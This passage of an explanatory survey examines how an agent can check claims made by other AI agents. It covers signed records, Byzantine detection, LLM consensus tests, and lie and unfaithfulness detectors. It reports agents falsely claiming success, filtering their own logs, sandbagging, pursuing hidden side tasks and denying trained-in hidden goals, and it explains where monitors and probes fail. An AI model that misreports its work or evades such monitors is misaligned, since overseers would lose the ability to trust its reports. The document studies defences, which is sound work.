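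With PCM, the receiver trusts the signer instead of the agent. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and checkpoints, because one key signs all three. Ghosh argues that the signer is much smaller and easier to protect than an agent, since the language model, its prompts and everything it reads stay outside the trusted part. Independent *witnesses* can also countersign each checkpoint after checking that it is consistent with earlier ones they saw, which exposes a signer that rewrites its history. But witnesses don't countersign grants, so they wouldn't stop a thief from forging Alice's.

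The strength of this reply depends on who runs the signer. If one company runs both the sender and the signer, PCM still protects the payments agent against hallucinations and injections, since neither gives the sender access to the keys. It doesn't protect against a company that wants refunds it isn't owed. For that, the payments agent needs records from someone with no stake in the refund. Sello's receipts come closer to this because the called service signs them, but a service could still collude with the operator. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services, which helps only if they don't fail together.

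The executor also needs to be trustworthy, because the signer records whatever the executor reports. PCM uses a tool's name to determine whether a call could have run tests. An executor could therefore create false proof that tests passed by reporting a successful web request under the name of a command-line tool.

### Evidence that has gone out of date

Each of PCM's claim types states that an event happened, but not that its result still holds. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the general form of this problem in language-model agents. An agent reads the state of something, somebody changes that state, and the agent acts on the old reading in a later step. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. In PCM, the change can happen between the event that the sender cites and the receiver's action.

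Ghosh suggests three defences. The receiver can set a maximum age for the oldest record in the evidence. The limit has to apply to the oldest record because a sender can always add newer ones. If the receiver knows when the thing it is checking last changed, for example when someone pushed the code it is about to merge, it can refuse any evidence from before that. For a file that it holds, the receiver can compute the hash itself, which rules out a later change.

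Limits on age will also produce false alarms, since an old test result is still correct if nothing relevant has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated. An audit update and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unfit for use. A rule that stops the agent on any new version stops it in both cases, while a rule that looks up the validation status when the agent writes stops it only after the failed validation. The more precise rule works only if the receiver can look up the current state, and a receiver that can do this has less need of the sender's evidence.

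For a later version, Ghosh plans to let the sender attach every record of its run from the cited event to the moment of sending. The records form a hash chain, so the sender can't leave out a later failure without breaking the chain. They would take about 1 KB each and still wouldn't show changes made by other runs or programs.

PCM also has no way to revoke a grant. If Alice changes her mind ten minutes into a one-hour grant, the sender can keep using it until it expires. To limit this risk, the signer refuses to issue grants that last longer than 24 hours.

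### What the sender leaves out

The sender also chooses which records to disclose. This protects privacy, but it means PCM's evidence can't show that something did *not* happen. The payments agent can't use it to confirm that nobody has already refunded order 81, and would have to check its own records.

Selection also weakens the evidence the sender does disclose. Suppose a broken program has a 10% chance of passing an unreliable test suite by luck. If the sender runs the suite once, a record of a pass is fairly good evidence that the program works. If it runs the suite 20 times and cites any pass it gets, a broken program will pass at least once 88% of the time, so the record is almost no evidence that the program works. Ghosh's planned chain of later records would not expose the failures that came before the pass.

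A similar problem affects public logs. As Figuera explains, if a log operator returns ten receipts when twenty exist, those ten still pass every cryptographic check. To guard against this, the operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log, or services could post each receipt to several logs. None of these measures would reveal an action that was never logged, like the fourth email that appeared only in the gateway's record.

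A receiver can decide for itself what evidence it needs. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a policy profile lists the checks that a message must pass before the receiver accepts it. For instance, a claim that someone received a message needs a receipt signed by the recipient. If a required record is missing, that counts against the claim, whatever else the sender attached. This causes a false alarm whenever an honest sender can't obtain the record.

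### Claims that leave no record

PCM covers only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a file. A successful test command doesn't prove that any tests ran, because some test programs accept options that select no tests and still report success. Ghosh therefore tells receivers to compare the command with a list of commands they accept.

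Such records would not catch many of the overstated successes that Yang and colleagues classified. For example, the coding agent that reported "Done" could have attached a genuine record of its passing tests. To catch the error, the receiver would have had to break "Done" into separate events, including an update to the pull request, and ask for a record of each.

Other claims don't describe an event that anyone could have recorded. An agent may report that a component is the likely cause of a fault, that a customer seems honest, or that a delivery will arrive by Friday. A record can establish at most the premises of such claims. If a model generates the claim that Alice seems stressed, Basu's system labels it an inference and checks that there are emails from Alice, but it doesn't check whether the emails support the conclusion.

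A defender of the strict view can answer that the sender should supply only recorded facts and let the receiver draw its own conclusions. That works for a refund, where the decision can depend on an approval and an amount, but less well for a forecast that the receiver requested because it lacks the skill to make one.

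## Combining reports from many agents

With attested records, the receiver has to trust whoever runs the signer instead of the sender. A receiver that combines reports from many agents doesn't have to trust any one party. If enough agents observed the same event, it can ask all of them and doesn't need to identify which are mistaken or lying.

Suppose the sender claims that Alice approved the refund in a support channel that eleven other agents were reading. The payments agent asks each of them whether she approved it, and each answers correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she did. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. The method doesn't need a log, so it also works for events that no system records, such as what a customer said on a call. To pass off a false approval, a sender has to corrupt several agents instead of one.

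### The Byzantine generals

The standard model of a group that contains liars is the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may send any message to anyone. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. Engineers now use the term *Byzantine agent* for any agent that may send arbitrary messages, including the most damaging ones.

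Three generals can't solve the problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant can collect three accounts of the order and follow the majority. In general, the loyal generals can be sure of success only if fewer than a third of the group are traitors. Signed messages remove this limit, because a traitor can no longer misquote the order he received.

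These guarantees assume that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them and notice when one is missing, and that every loyal general follows the procedure exactly.

The payments agent's problem is easier in one respect, because a traitor gains nothing by telling different receivers different things when only one agent decides. But the agent has to work out what happened, and honest witnesses can be wrong about that. Engineers study this version of the problem as distributed detection.

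### The fusion centre

In distributed detection, several sensors observe the same thing and each sends a yes-or-no report to a *fusion centre*, which makes the decision. The sensors might be radios that report whether a frequency is in use. The fusion centre corresponds to the receiver and weighs each report by its likelihood ratio.

In the refund example, an agent that answers "no, she didn't approve" acts as an alarm with d = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Each "no" multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 4, and each "yes" divides them by 4. If eight agents say "no" and three say "yes", the combined factor is 4⁸ / 4³ = 4⁵, or 1,024. The probability that the claim is false rises from the base rate of 10% to 99.1%.

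If all the reporters are equally reliable, only the number of "no" answers matters, and the rule becomes "reject the claim if at least K of the N agents say no". The base rate determines K. In this example, K is seven if the payments agent considers both kinds of error equally bad. Six "no" answers out of eleven are a majority, but they are too few to reject the claim when only one claim in ten is false.

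### The share of liars that blinds the receiver

The calculation changes if some of the agents lie. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) assumes that an attacker controls a fraction b of the sensors. These sensors observe the event as accurately as the honest ones, but they may flip their answers before sending them. The fusion centre, which combines the answers, knows b but not which sensors the attacker controls.

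Suppose honest agents are right 80% of the time and Byzantine agents always flip. A report is then correct if it comes from an honest agent that observed correctly or from a Byzantine agent that observed wrongly:

share of correct reports = 0.8 × (1 − b) + 0.2 × b = 0.8 − 0.6b

At b = 0.3, an agent says "no" with probability 62% if Alice didn't approve and 38% if she did, so a "no" is still evidence that she didn't. At b = 0.5, both probabilities are 50%, so the reports carry no information and the receiver can do no better than use the base rate. Kailkhura and colleagues call a fusion centre in this position *blind*.

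The result doesn't depend on the 80%. Let u be the probability that a Byzantine agent turns a "no" into a "yes", and v the probability that it turns a "yes" into a "no". The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of a report from the whole group is

(d − f) × (1 − b(u + v))

where d and f are the rates for an honest agent. The gap closes when b = 1 / (u + v). Since u and v can't exceed 1, the smallest b that closes it is one half. At that point neither better observers nor more of them would help.

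Well before that point, the reports lose most of their value:

| Share of agents that always flip | Correct reports | Likelihood ratio of one "no" | Weight of eight "no" against three "yes" | Agents needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 | 1,024 to 1 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 1.63 | about 12 to 1 | about 45 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 1.27 | about 3 to 1 | about 185 |
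| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 to 1 | no number is enough |

A receiver that assumes every agent is honest would treat an eight-to-three vote that a claim is false as near proof. If three in ten agents flip their answers, the same vote only raises the probability that the claim is false from 10% to about 56%.

When more than half the agents are Byzantine, flipping every answer is no longer a good attack. At b = 0.8, only 32% of reports would be correct, and a receiver that knew b could invert each one. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) shows that the attackers can still make the reports uninformative by flipping less often. At b = 0.8, they can do this by each flipping 62.5% of their answers.

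The limit of one half also assumes that the Byzantine sensors know only what they observed. An agent that invented Alice's approval knows that she never gave it, and it can tell its accomplices. If Byzantine agents know the truth and always report the opposite, the share of correct reports is 0.8 × (1 − b), which reaches 50% at b = 0.375. Against such agents, the payments agent could be blind with five Byzantine agents out of thirteen. Here the limit does depend on the accuracy of the honest agents, and it would return to one half if they were always right.

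All these figures assume that reports are conditionally independent, which may not hold for agents built on the same language model.

### A secondary signal about each reporter

An attacker can sometimes make up half the group by pretending to be many agents, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Software agents are especially vulnerable because an operator can easily start more copies. *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence for groups of robots that works even when most of the reporters are malicious.

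As a defence, the fusion centre obtains a *trust value* along with each robot's report. This is a noisy measurement of the robot rather than the event it reports, and it tends to be higher for legitimate robots. In the experiment, it comes from the radio signal. A robot that pretends to be several robots sends all their messages itself, so the transmissions have unusually similar physical profiles. Software compares these profiles and gives each robot a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a pass. Of the readings from legitimate robots, 83.5% passed, as did 16.9% of those from malicious robots.

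This is about as accurate as the agents in the refund example, yet it makes a large difference. With five legitimate robots and six malicious ones, an average of 4.2 legitimate robots and 1.0 malicious robot pass. The malicious share falls from 55% before the check to about 20% after it, well below the blinding limit. At the same pass rates, about 83% of the group would have to be malicious for as many malicious robots as legitimate ones to pass.

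A trust value is also available the first time agents interact, while methods that learn whom to trust need a record of past interactions. Many of these methods fail when most of the group is malicious, because they treat the majority's answer as correct.

### Classifying the reporters first

Cavorsi and colleagues propose two ways to use trust values. In one, the two-stage method, the fusion centre first decides which robots to trust, using only their trust values. It then discards the other robots' reports and applies the ordinary likelihood-ratio test to the remaining reports.

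The first stage has to balance two errors: discarding a legitimate robot, which loses useful evidence, and keeping a malicious one, which lets in a false report. To set the threshold, the fusion centre needs an upper limit on the share of malicious robots. It then chooses the threshold that makes errors least likely in the worst case, where the share of malicious robots is at that limit and they are always wrong. If the limit is so high that using any report would do more harm than good, the fusion centre ignores every report and relies on the base rate. In a simulation with ten robots, where 80% of legitimate and 20% of malicious robots passed, this happened once about 80% of the group was malicious.

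In the second stage, the two possible reports can have different weights. The robots in the experiment reported whether a road had traffic. Legitimate robots missed traffic 21% of the time when it was present and reported it 8% of the time when it was absent. A report of traffic therefore multiplied the odds of traffic by 0.79 / 0.08, or 9.9, while a report of no traffic divided them by 0.92 / 0.21, or 4.4.

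### Estimating honesty and truth together

If a robot's report contradicts those of several others with high trust values, that is evidence that the robot may be malicious. The two-stage method ignores this evidence, but the joint method uses it. The joint method also doesn't need a limit on the number of malicious robots.

For each possible answer, "traffic" and "no traffic", the fusion centre looks for the explanation that best fits all the reports and trust values. An explanation specifies which robots are malicious and how often they misreport. The fusion centre then divides the probability of the data under the best "traffic" explanation by their probability under the best "no traffic" explanation, and chooses "traffic" if this ratio exceeds the prior odds against traffic.

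Cavorsi and colleagues found a way to avoid searching every possible labelling of the robots, of which there are 2,048 for eleven robots and twice as many with each robot added. For any fixed misreporting rate, the fusion centre can label each robot separately by comparing two probabilities. The best rate is always a simple fraction, such as two malicious robots out of five, so with eleven robots there are at most 122 rates to try. The work grows with the cube of the number of robots instead of doubling with each one added.

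### The traffic experiment

Cavorsi and colleagues tested both methods with eleven robots driving around a model road network with six segments for 15 minutes. A segment counted as having traffic if at least two robots were on it. Five robots were legitimate, three were malicious, and three were fake identities created by the malicious robots. The malicious robots knew the true traffic and reported the opposite 99% of the time.

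The fusion centre made 61,233 decisions, with these results:

| Method | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Knows which robots are malicious and ignores them | 19.5% |
| Joint method | 29.0% |
| Two-stage method | 30.5% |
| Reputation from five past decisions | 49.1% |
| Reputation from one past decision | 50.8% |
| Trusts every robot | 52.0% |

A receiver that trusted everyone did slightly worse than a coin toss. Both new methods did much better with a malicious majority, and neither had to know in advance which robots were lying.

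A fusion centre that ignored every robot and always answered "no traffic" would be wrong about 35.7% of the time, the share of cases in which the team's earlier measurements found traffic. Against this more demanding baseline, the two-stage method achieved about a third of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the liars would bring, and the joint method about two-fifths. Part of the difficulty was that 28.1% of the decisions concerned segments with only malicious robots on them, where even a fusion centre that knew which robots were lying had no honest report to use.

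The gap of 1.5 percentage points between the two methods is weak evidence that the joint method is better, because the 61,233 decisions are far from independent. The fusion centre made 30 decisions per second for each occupied segment, all during one 15-minute run. The joint method also made fewer errors in the simulations, but it needed more computation.

### What the robot methods assume

Both methods assume that a robot's trust value depends only on whether the robot is legitimate, not on its report or on the truth. If a robot could disguise its radio profile just before it lied, the fusion centre would weigh the false report using a misleading trust value. The fusion centre must also have figures for how often legitimate and malicious robots pass, and how often legitimate robots misreport. The team measured the robots' error rates beforehand by comparing their behaviour with the true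 traffic.

Another assumption is that malicious robots don't cooperate, meaning that they all misreport at the same rate and their reports are conditionally independent. The experiment was a weak test of this assumption because its malicious robots lied 99% of the time, which left them little to coordinate. Robots that do cooperate might tell the truth most of the time and all lie about the same road.

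The joint method is more vulnerable to such an attack because it estimates a single misreporting rate from the reports. The two-stage method is already designed for malicious robots that are always wrong, and coordination can't make their reports any worse. But accomplices could still defeat it if they found a way to pass the first stage together.

Language-model agents have no radio profile. The nearest equivalent might be evidence of who runs them, such as a shared server or signing key, which could show that one operator controls many identities. This evidence would not help against prompt injection, because an honest operator's agent still has the same server and key when it follows instructions from a malicious web page. It also would not identify an agent that is mistaken.

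### Language-model agents that try to agree

Classical theory assumes that honest participants carry out the procedure correctly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In its game, each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents propose a number with a short justification, read one another's proposals, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if all the honest ones then hold the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. They have no reason to prefer any particular number.

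Even without a Byzantine agent, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in success. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games when the instructions didn't mention Byzantine agents. Adding a warning that some might be present lowered this to 59.1%, even though there were none.

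Berdoz and colleagues then put eight honest agents together with one to four Byzantine agents. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make the success rate collapse, even though the eight honest agents could end the game without it, since that took only six votes out of nine. It was also weaker than the traitors in the 1982 Byzantine generals problem, because it had to send the same message to everyone. A classical algorithm would have guaranteed agreement, since one traitor in nine is far below the limit of a third. Most failed games failed because the honest agents ran out of time, and the Byzantine agents rarely caused a wrong result.

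A stalled vote is less dangerous for the payments agent than a false one, because the agent can withhold the refund when a vote stalls. But one hostile agent could then block every refund by stalling every vote.

The failures come from letting the models improvise the procedure. Without Byzantine agents, the group could agree after one exchange if each agent announced its starting number and everyone adopted the lowest. A few lines of code can do that, so a sensible design would have a program do the counting and ask the agents only for their observations. The study used two small models from one family and one Byzantine strategy, with 25 games for each setting, so it is weak evidence of how the strongest models would do.

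### Letting the receiver judge confidence

A group of agents can also try to weight its members' answers by confidence. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, uses the confidence that each agent reports about itself, and a Byzantine agent can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the receiver works out the confidence itself. Each agent proceeds as follows:

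1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and uses its own model to score each answer it receives.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours it expects.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the remaining ones, and returns to the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

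The agents need enough connections that discarding F neighbours doesn't cut any agent off. Lee and colleagues require that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. They prove that this keeps information flowing through the network, and that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The receiver's own model does both the comparing and the scoring, so the second guarantee depends on how well that model judges answers.

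In one test, seven agents worked on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Four used a stronger model, two used a weaker one, and one was an adversarial agent that gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. After six rounds with CP-WBFT, the majority of the honest agents was wrong on every problem in all three network layouts. With SAC, the majority was right on 77% to 83% of the problems.

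A second test used problems from another competition, HMMT-25, with four agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversarial agents. The honest majority answered 10% of the problems correctly under CP-WBFT and 93.3% under SAC.

The comparison puts CP-WBFT at a disadvantage because the attack targets its known weakness by having the adversary claim certainty. An attack on SAC would instead use an answer written to persuade the receiver's own model, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

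SAC can also make good agents less accurate. In the HMMT-25 test, all four honest agents began with the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote among the seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%. After six rounds of discussion, the honest majority scored 93.3%. On AIME 2025, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 74–78% to 67–70%, while the weaker agents improved. Both groups improved on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. Six rounds with seven agents take 91 language model calls, compared with seven for a single vote.

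SAC suits mathematics because the receiver can work through a proposed solution and find mistakes. The receiver can't check Alice's approval this way, because the text "Alice approved up to $200" reads the same whether or not she did. A receiver that scores this text is judging how plausible it sounds. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

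### Agreement and truth

A procedure for reaching agreement can work perfectly and still leave every agent with a false belief. In the generals problem, if a treacherous commander sends everyone the same order, all the loyal lieutenants obey it, which is all the procedure guarantees in that case. Likewise, if the sender tells eleven agents that Alice approved the refund, a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol can make sure that they all hold the same message, but none of them would know whether Alice had approved it.

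In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, no starting number is more correct than another, so the game tests agreement separately from correctness. Lee and colleagues ran tests on problems with right and wrong answers, and the honest majority under CP-WBFT was wrong on every AIME problem.

The fusion centre can estimate the truth only because each honest sensor has made its own observation and is right more often than not. The payments agent should therefore ask each agent how it knows. Suppose all eleven agents say "yes", but only two were reading the channel at the time and the other nine heard about the approval from the sender. The payments agent should then count only the two first-hand reports. Under the assumptions of the first example, these would reduce the odds that the claim is false by a factor of 16, while eleven independent reports would reduce them by a factor of about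 4 million.

An agent's explanation of how it knows something is also a claim, and a Byzantine agent can falsely say it was in the channel. A membership list from whoever runs the channel would show who could have seen the message, but not who read it. For many claims, such as what an agent found in a file that only it opened, the sender was the only witness, so there are no other reports to combine.

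## Scoring each report with a detector

Even when only the sender observed an event, it leaves traces, including the commands it ran, the files it produced, the wording of its report and the internal computation behind that wording. A detector uses such traces to score the report.

This approach needs no new protocol and no other observer. A detector can also assess claims that no single record states, such as "the fix works", by judging whether the evidence supports them. Researchers can measure its detection and false-alarm rates on past cases, so a receiver can use its output directly in Bayes' rule.

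### Checking each claim against the work record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and used their categories of unfaithful claims to guide it. It works as follows:

1. It reads the complete report, together with the conversation and tool records that came before it. It doesn't see anything that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint.
2. It picks out the claims that those records could support or contradict.
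3. It compares each claim with the records. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the right version and whether the agent finished every part of the task.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the excerpt, the evidence and its reasons.

In one case, FaithDetector caught a mismatch between a report, which said that a list had "infinite scroll", and the saved code, which fetched more entries only when the user pressed a "Load more" button.

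Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 419 reports from their survey and scored it on 2,356 claims, using the annotators' labels as ground truth. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (recall, or d) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
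| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (f) | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these two scores, so the rarer unfaithful claims count as much as the faithful ones. The 95% interval for the 12.64-point improvement runs from 9.71 to 15.49 points.

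A receiver can use d and f in Bayes' rule, but not macro-F1. An alarm from FaithDetector multiplies the odds that a claim is false by about 39, and the absence of an alarm divides them by about 7.5. For the baseline, the factors are about 14 and 2.4. These figures apply to single claims, and a report usually contains several. If false alarms are independent, a faithful report with six claims would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm from FaithDetector.

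Some false alarms occur because FaithDetector applies a stricter standard of evidence than the annotators did. For example, it flagged the claim about the newly installed file, which the annotators had accepted as a normal effect of the installation.

The annotators judged the claims using the same records that FaithDetector reads, and the scoring left out claims that those records couldn't settle. The test therefore measures how well FaithDetector matches a careful reader of the records. It provides little evidence about how often the detector would find the truth when the records are incomplete or wrong.

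### When the record is incomplete

A sender can damage the record without intending to. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. A careful detector could notice that "no fixes applied" doesn't mean "no errors", but the filter would have removed any warning the tool printed. A dishonest sender that controls its own log could invent the evidence.

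Many receivers also never see the sender's work record. Yang and colleagues note that subagents often return only a summary to the agent coordinating them. If the payments agent receives a refund request without that record, FaithDetector has nothing to compare the request with.

Attested records would keep the sender from inventing evidence, and a detector could flag cases where a genuine record, such as the one showing the 225 passing tests, doesn't support the claim.

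### Judges that trust confident wording

Confident wording can mislead a language model used as a detector. Advani asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed its task in the customer-service runs described earlier, and measured their performance by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

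No judge exceeded 0.65 under any of five prompts, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review. Giving three of the judges the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, didn't help. Removing the agent's closing message gave the best result, 0.640, and helped four of the five judges, but by at most 0.08.

Advani concludes that the judges are swayed by confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored runs that ended in a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that ended in an admission of failure. Some of this gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. The low AUROC is stronger evidence of a problem, because it measures how well the judges distinguish false claims of success from true ones.

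A much simpler detector did better. Advani trained a classifier on how often words and word pairs appeared in runs with known outcomes, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms.

Advani contrasts this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is misleading. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, against nearly half in the judge's test. A judge that flags 10% of the runs in the judge's test can't find more than about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is right. The AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.64 give a better comparison, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

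The classifier learns the vocabulary of particular tasks. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, it rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the classifier and the judges flipped in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

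FaithDetector is also a prompted language model, so these results don't rule out model judges in general. It uses a newer model than Advani's judges and checks each claim separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole task. The labels also differ, since Advani's depended on the final state of a database, whereas Yang and colleagues took theirs from records that the detector could read. It isn't clear how much each of these differences affected the results.

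### Grading the work again

A receiver that can check an agent's work doesn't have to judge how convincing the report sounds. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic graders. A program first uses pattern matching to decide whether the agent's final message claims success. It then reruns the task's grader on the files the agent saved. If the agent claimed success and the rerun shows a genuine failure, the program confirms that the claim was false. If the grader can't run again, the program leaves the claim unconfirmed.

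The fresh grading matters because the recorded score may be wrong. An agent that correctly claimed success would look dishonest if someone had recorded its score as zero by mistake. Running the grader again can expose such a mistake but may repeat any error in the grader itself.

On 97 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the number of confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language-model judge then sorted the claims by severity and classified 26 of Sonnet's 55 as "hard", meaning the agent had presented work with a concrete defect as verified. The other 29 were mostly overclaims without such a defect.

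Sediqin and colleagues call a confirmed false claim a "lie", but state that the check doesn't show that the agent knew its claim was false. The check uses only the final message and a new grading of the saved work. If one agent makes an arithmetic slip and believes its answer, while another invents the same wrong answer, and both save the same file and report success, they get the same verdict. The grader may also compare the work with a reference answer that neither agent saw. To show that an agent knew its claim was false, the receiver would need evidence of what the agent had seen or worked out before it wrote the message.

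The payments agent could use this method to check the claim that the refund tests passed, by running the tests itself on the current code. This would also catch the outdated passes that Ghosh's protocol accepted. It wouldn't help with Alice's approval, because an approval can't be rerun.

### Reading the sender's activations

Other detectors look inside the sender's model for signs that it represents its statement as false. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or word fragment. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers train it on activations from true and false statements that the model should be able to distinguish. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores a statement by a weighted sum of the activations. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model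 has already computed.

The receiver needs unusual access to use a probe. It must either run the sender's model itself or have both the full transcript and a copy of the model to recompute the activations. Otherwise it has to rely on the sender's operator to run the probe, and the operator's score is then another claim to verify.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of them, the label depends only on whether a statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. To score an agent's actions, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No", then "Yes", and compare the probe's two scores.

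They tested this on SHADE-Arena, where some agents have secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. With the largest Qwen model as the agent, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language-model monitor that saw only the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did.

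The researchers set the 1% threshold on the same runs they used for the test, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. The Anthropic and OpenAI monitors did poorly because the providers blocked many of the requests, so the test doesn't show how probes compare with the strongest commercial models.

Probes can also distinguish true reports from false ones when a reader could not tell them apart from the text. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

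The results depend on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions said the customer was on the free tier, where the model was trained to behave normally, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. With d and f both at 2%, an alarm carries no information. The researchers suggest that in this role the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal. But a receiver that trusted a denial because the probe raised no alarm would still be wrong about how the model treats enterprise customers.

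### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that detectors can lose most of their accuracy on a new kind of lie. They produced prompted lies by instructing or pressuring ordinary models to answer trivia questions falsely. Their trained lies came from 13 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One had learned that its user was female. It used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

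They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of d and 1 − f, so that guessing gives 0.5. The medians were as follows:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
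| Classifier based on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer itself is close to guessing on trained lies, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still help distinguish lies from honest answers. Any detector with that AUROC has a threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.625. The poor result therefore seems to come partly from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary answers to instructions.

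A language-model judge that read the model's written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours such a judge.

Even results on prompted lies can be unreliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from scores for individual word fragments instead of whole responses. When they corrected the error, the detection rate on one set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

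Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of the same model organisms and one of their own. The probes' median AUROC was 90.8%, so more varied training data and activations from several layers may overcome much of the weakness. However, a simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying that its answer was false, did equally well, with a median of 91.3%. These figures don't show that a threshold would still work for an unfamiliar sender.

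The probe did worst on a model that had learned to underperform on maths questions, with an AUROC of 63%. This rose to 93% once the transcript included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not have believed that it underperforms, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. They offer other evidence for this, but researchers could excuse almost any missed lie this way unless they can independently establish what a model believes.

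### Why labels for intent are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three difficulties:

- *Reflex.* A dog may whine at the door to get into the garden because whining has worked before, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a response to the name.
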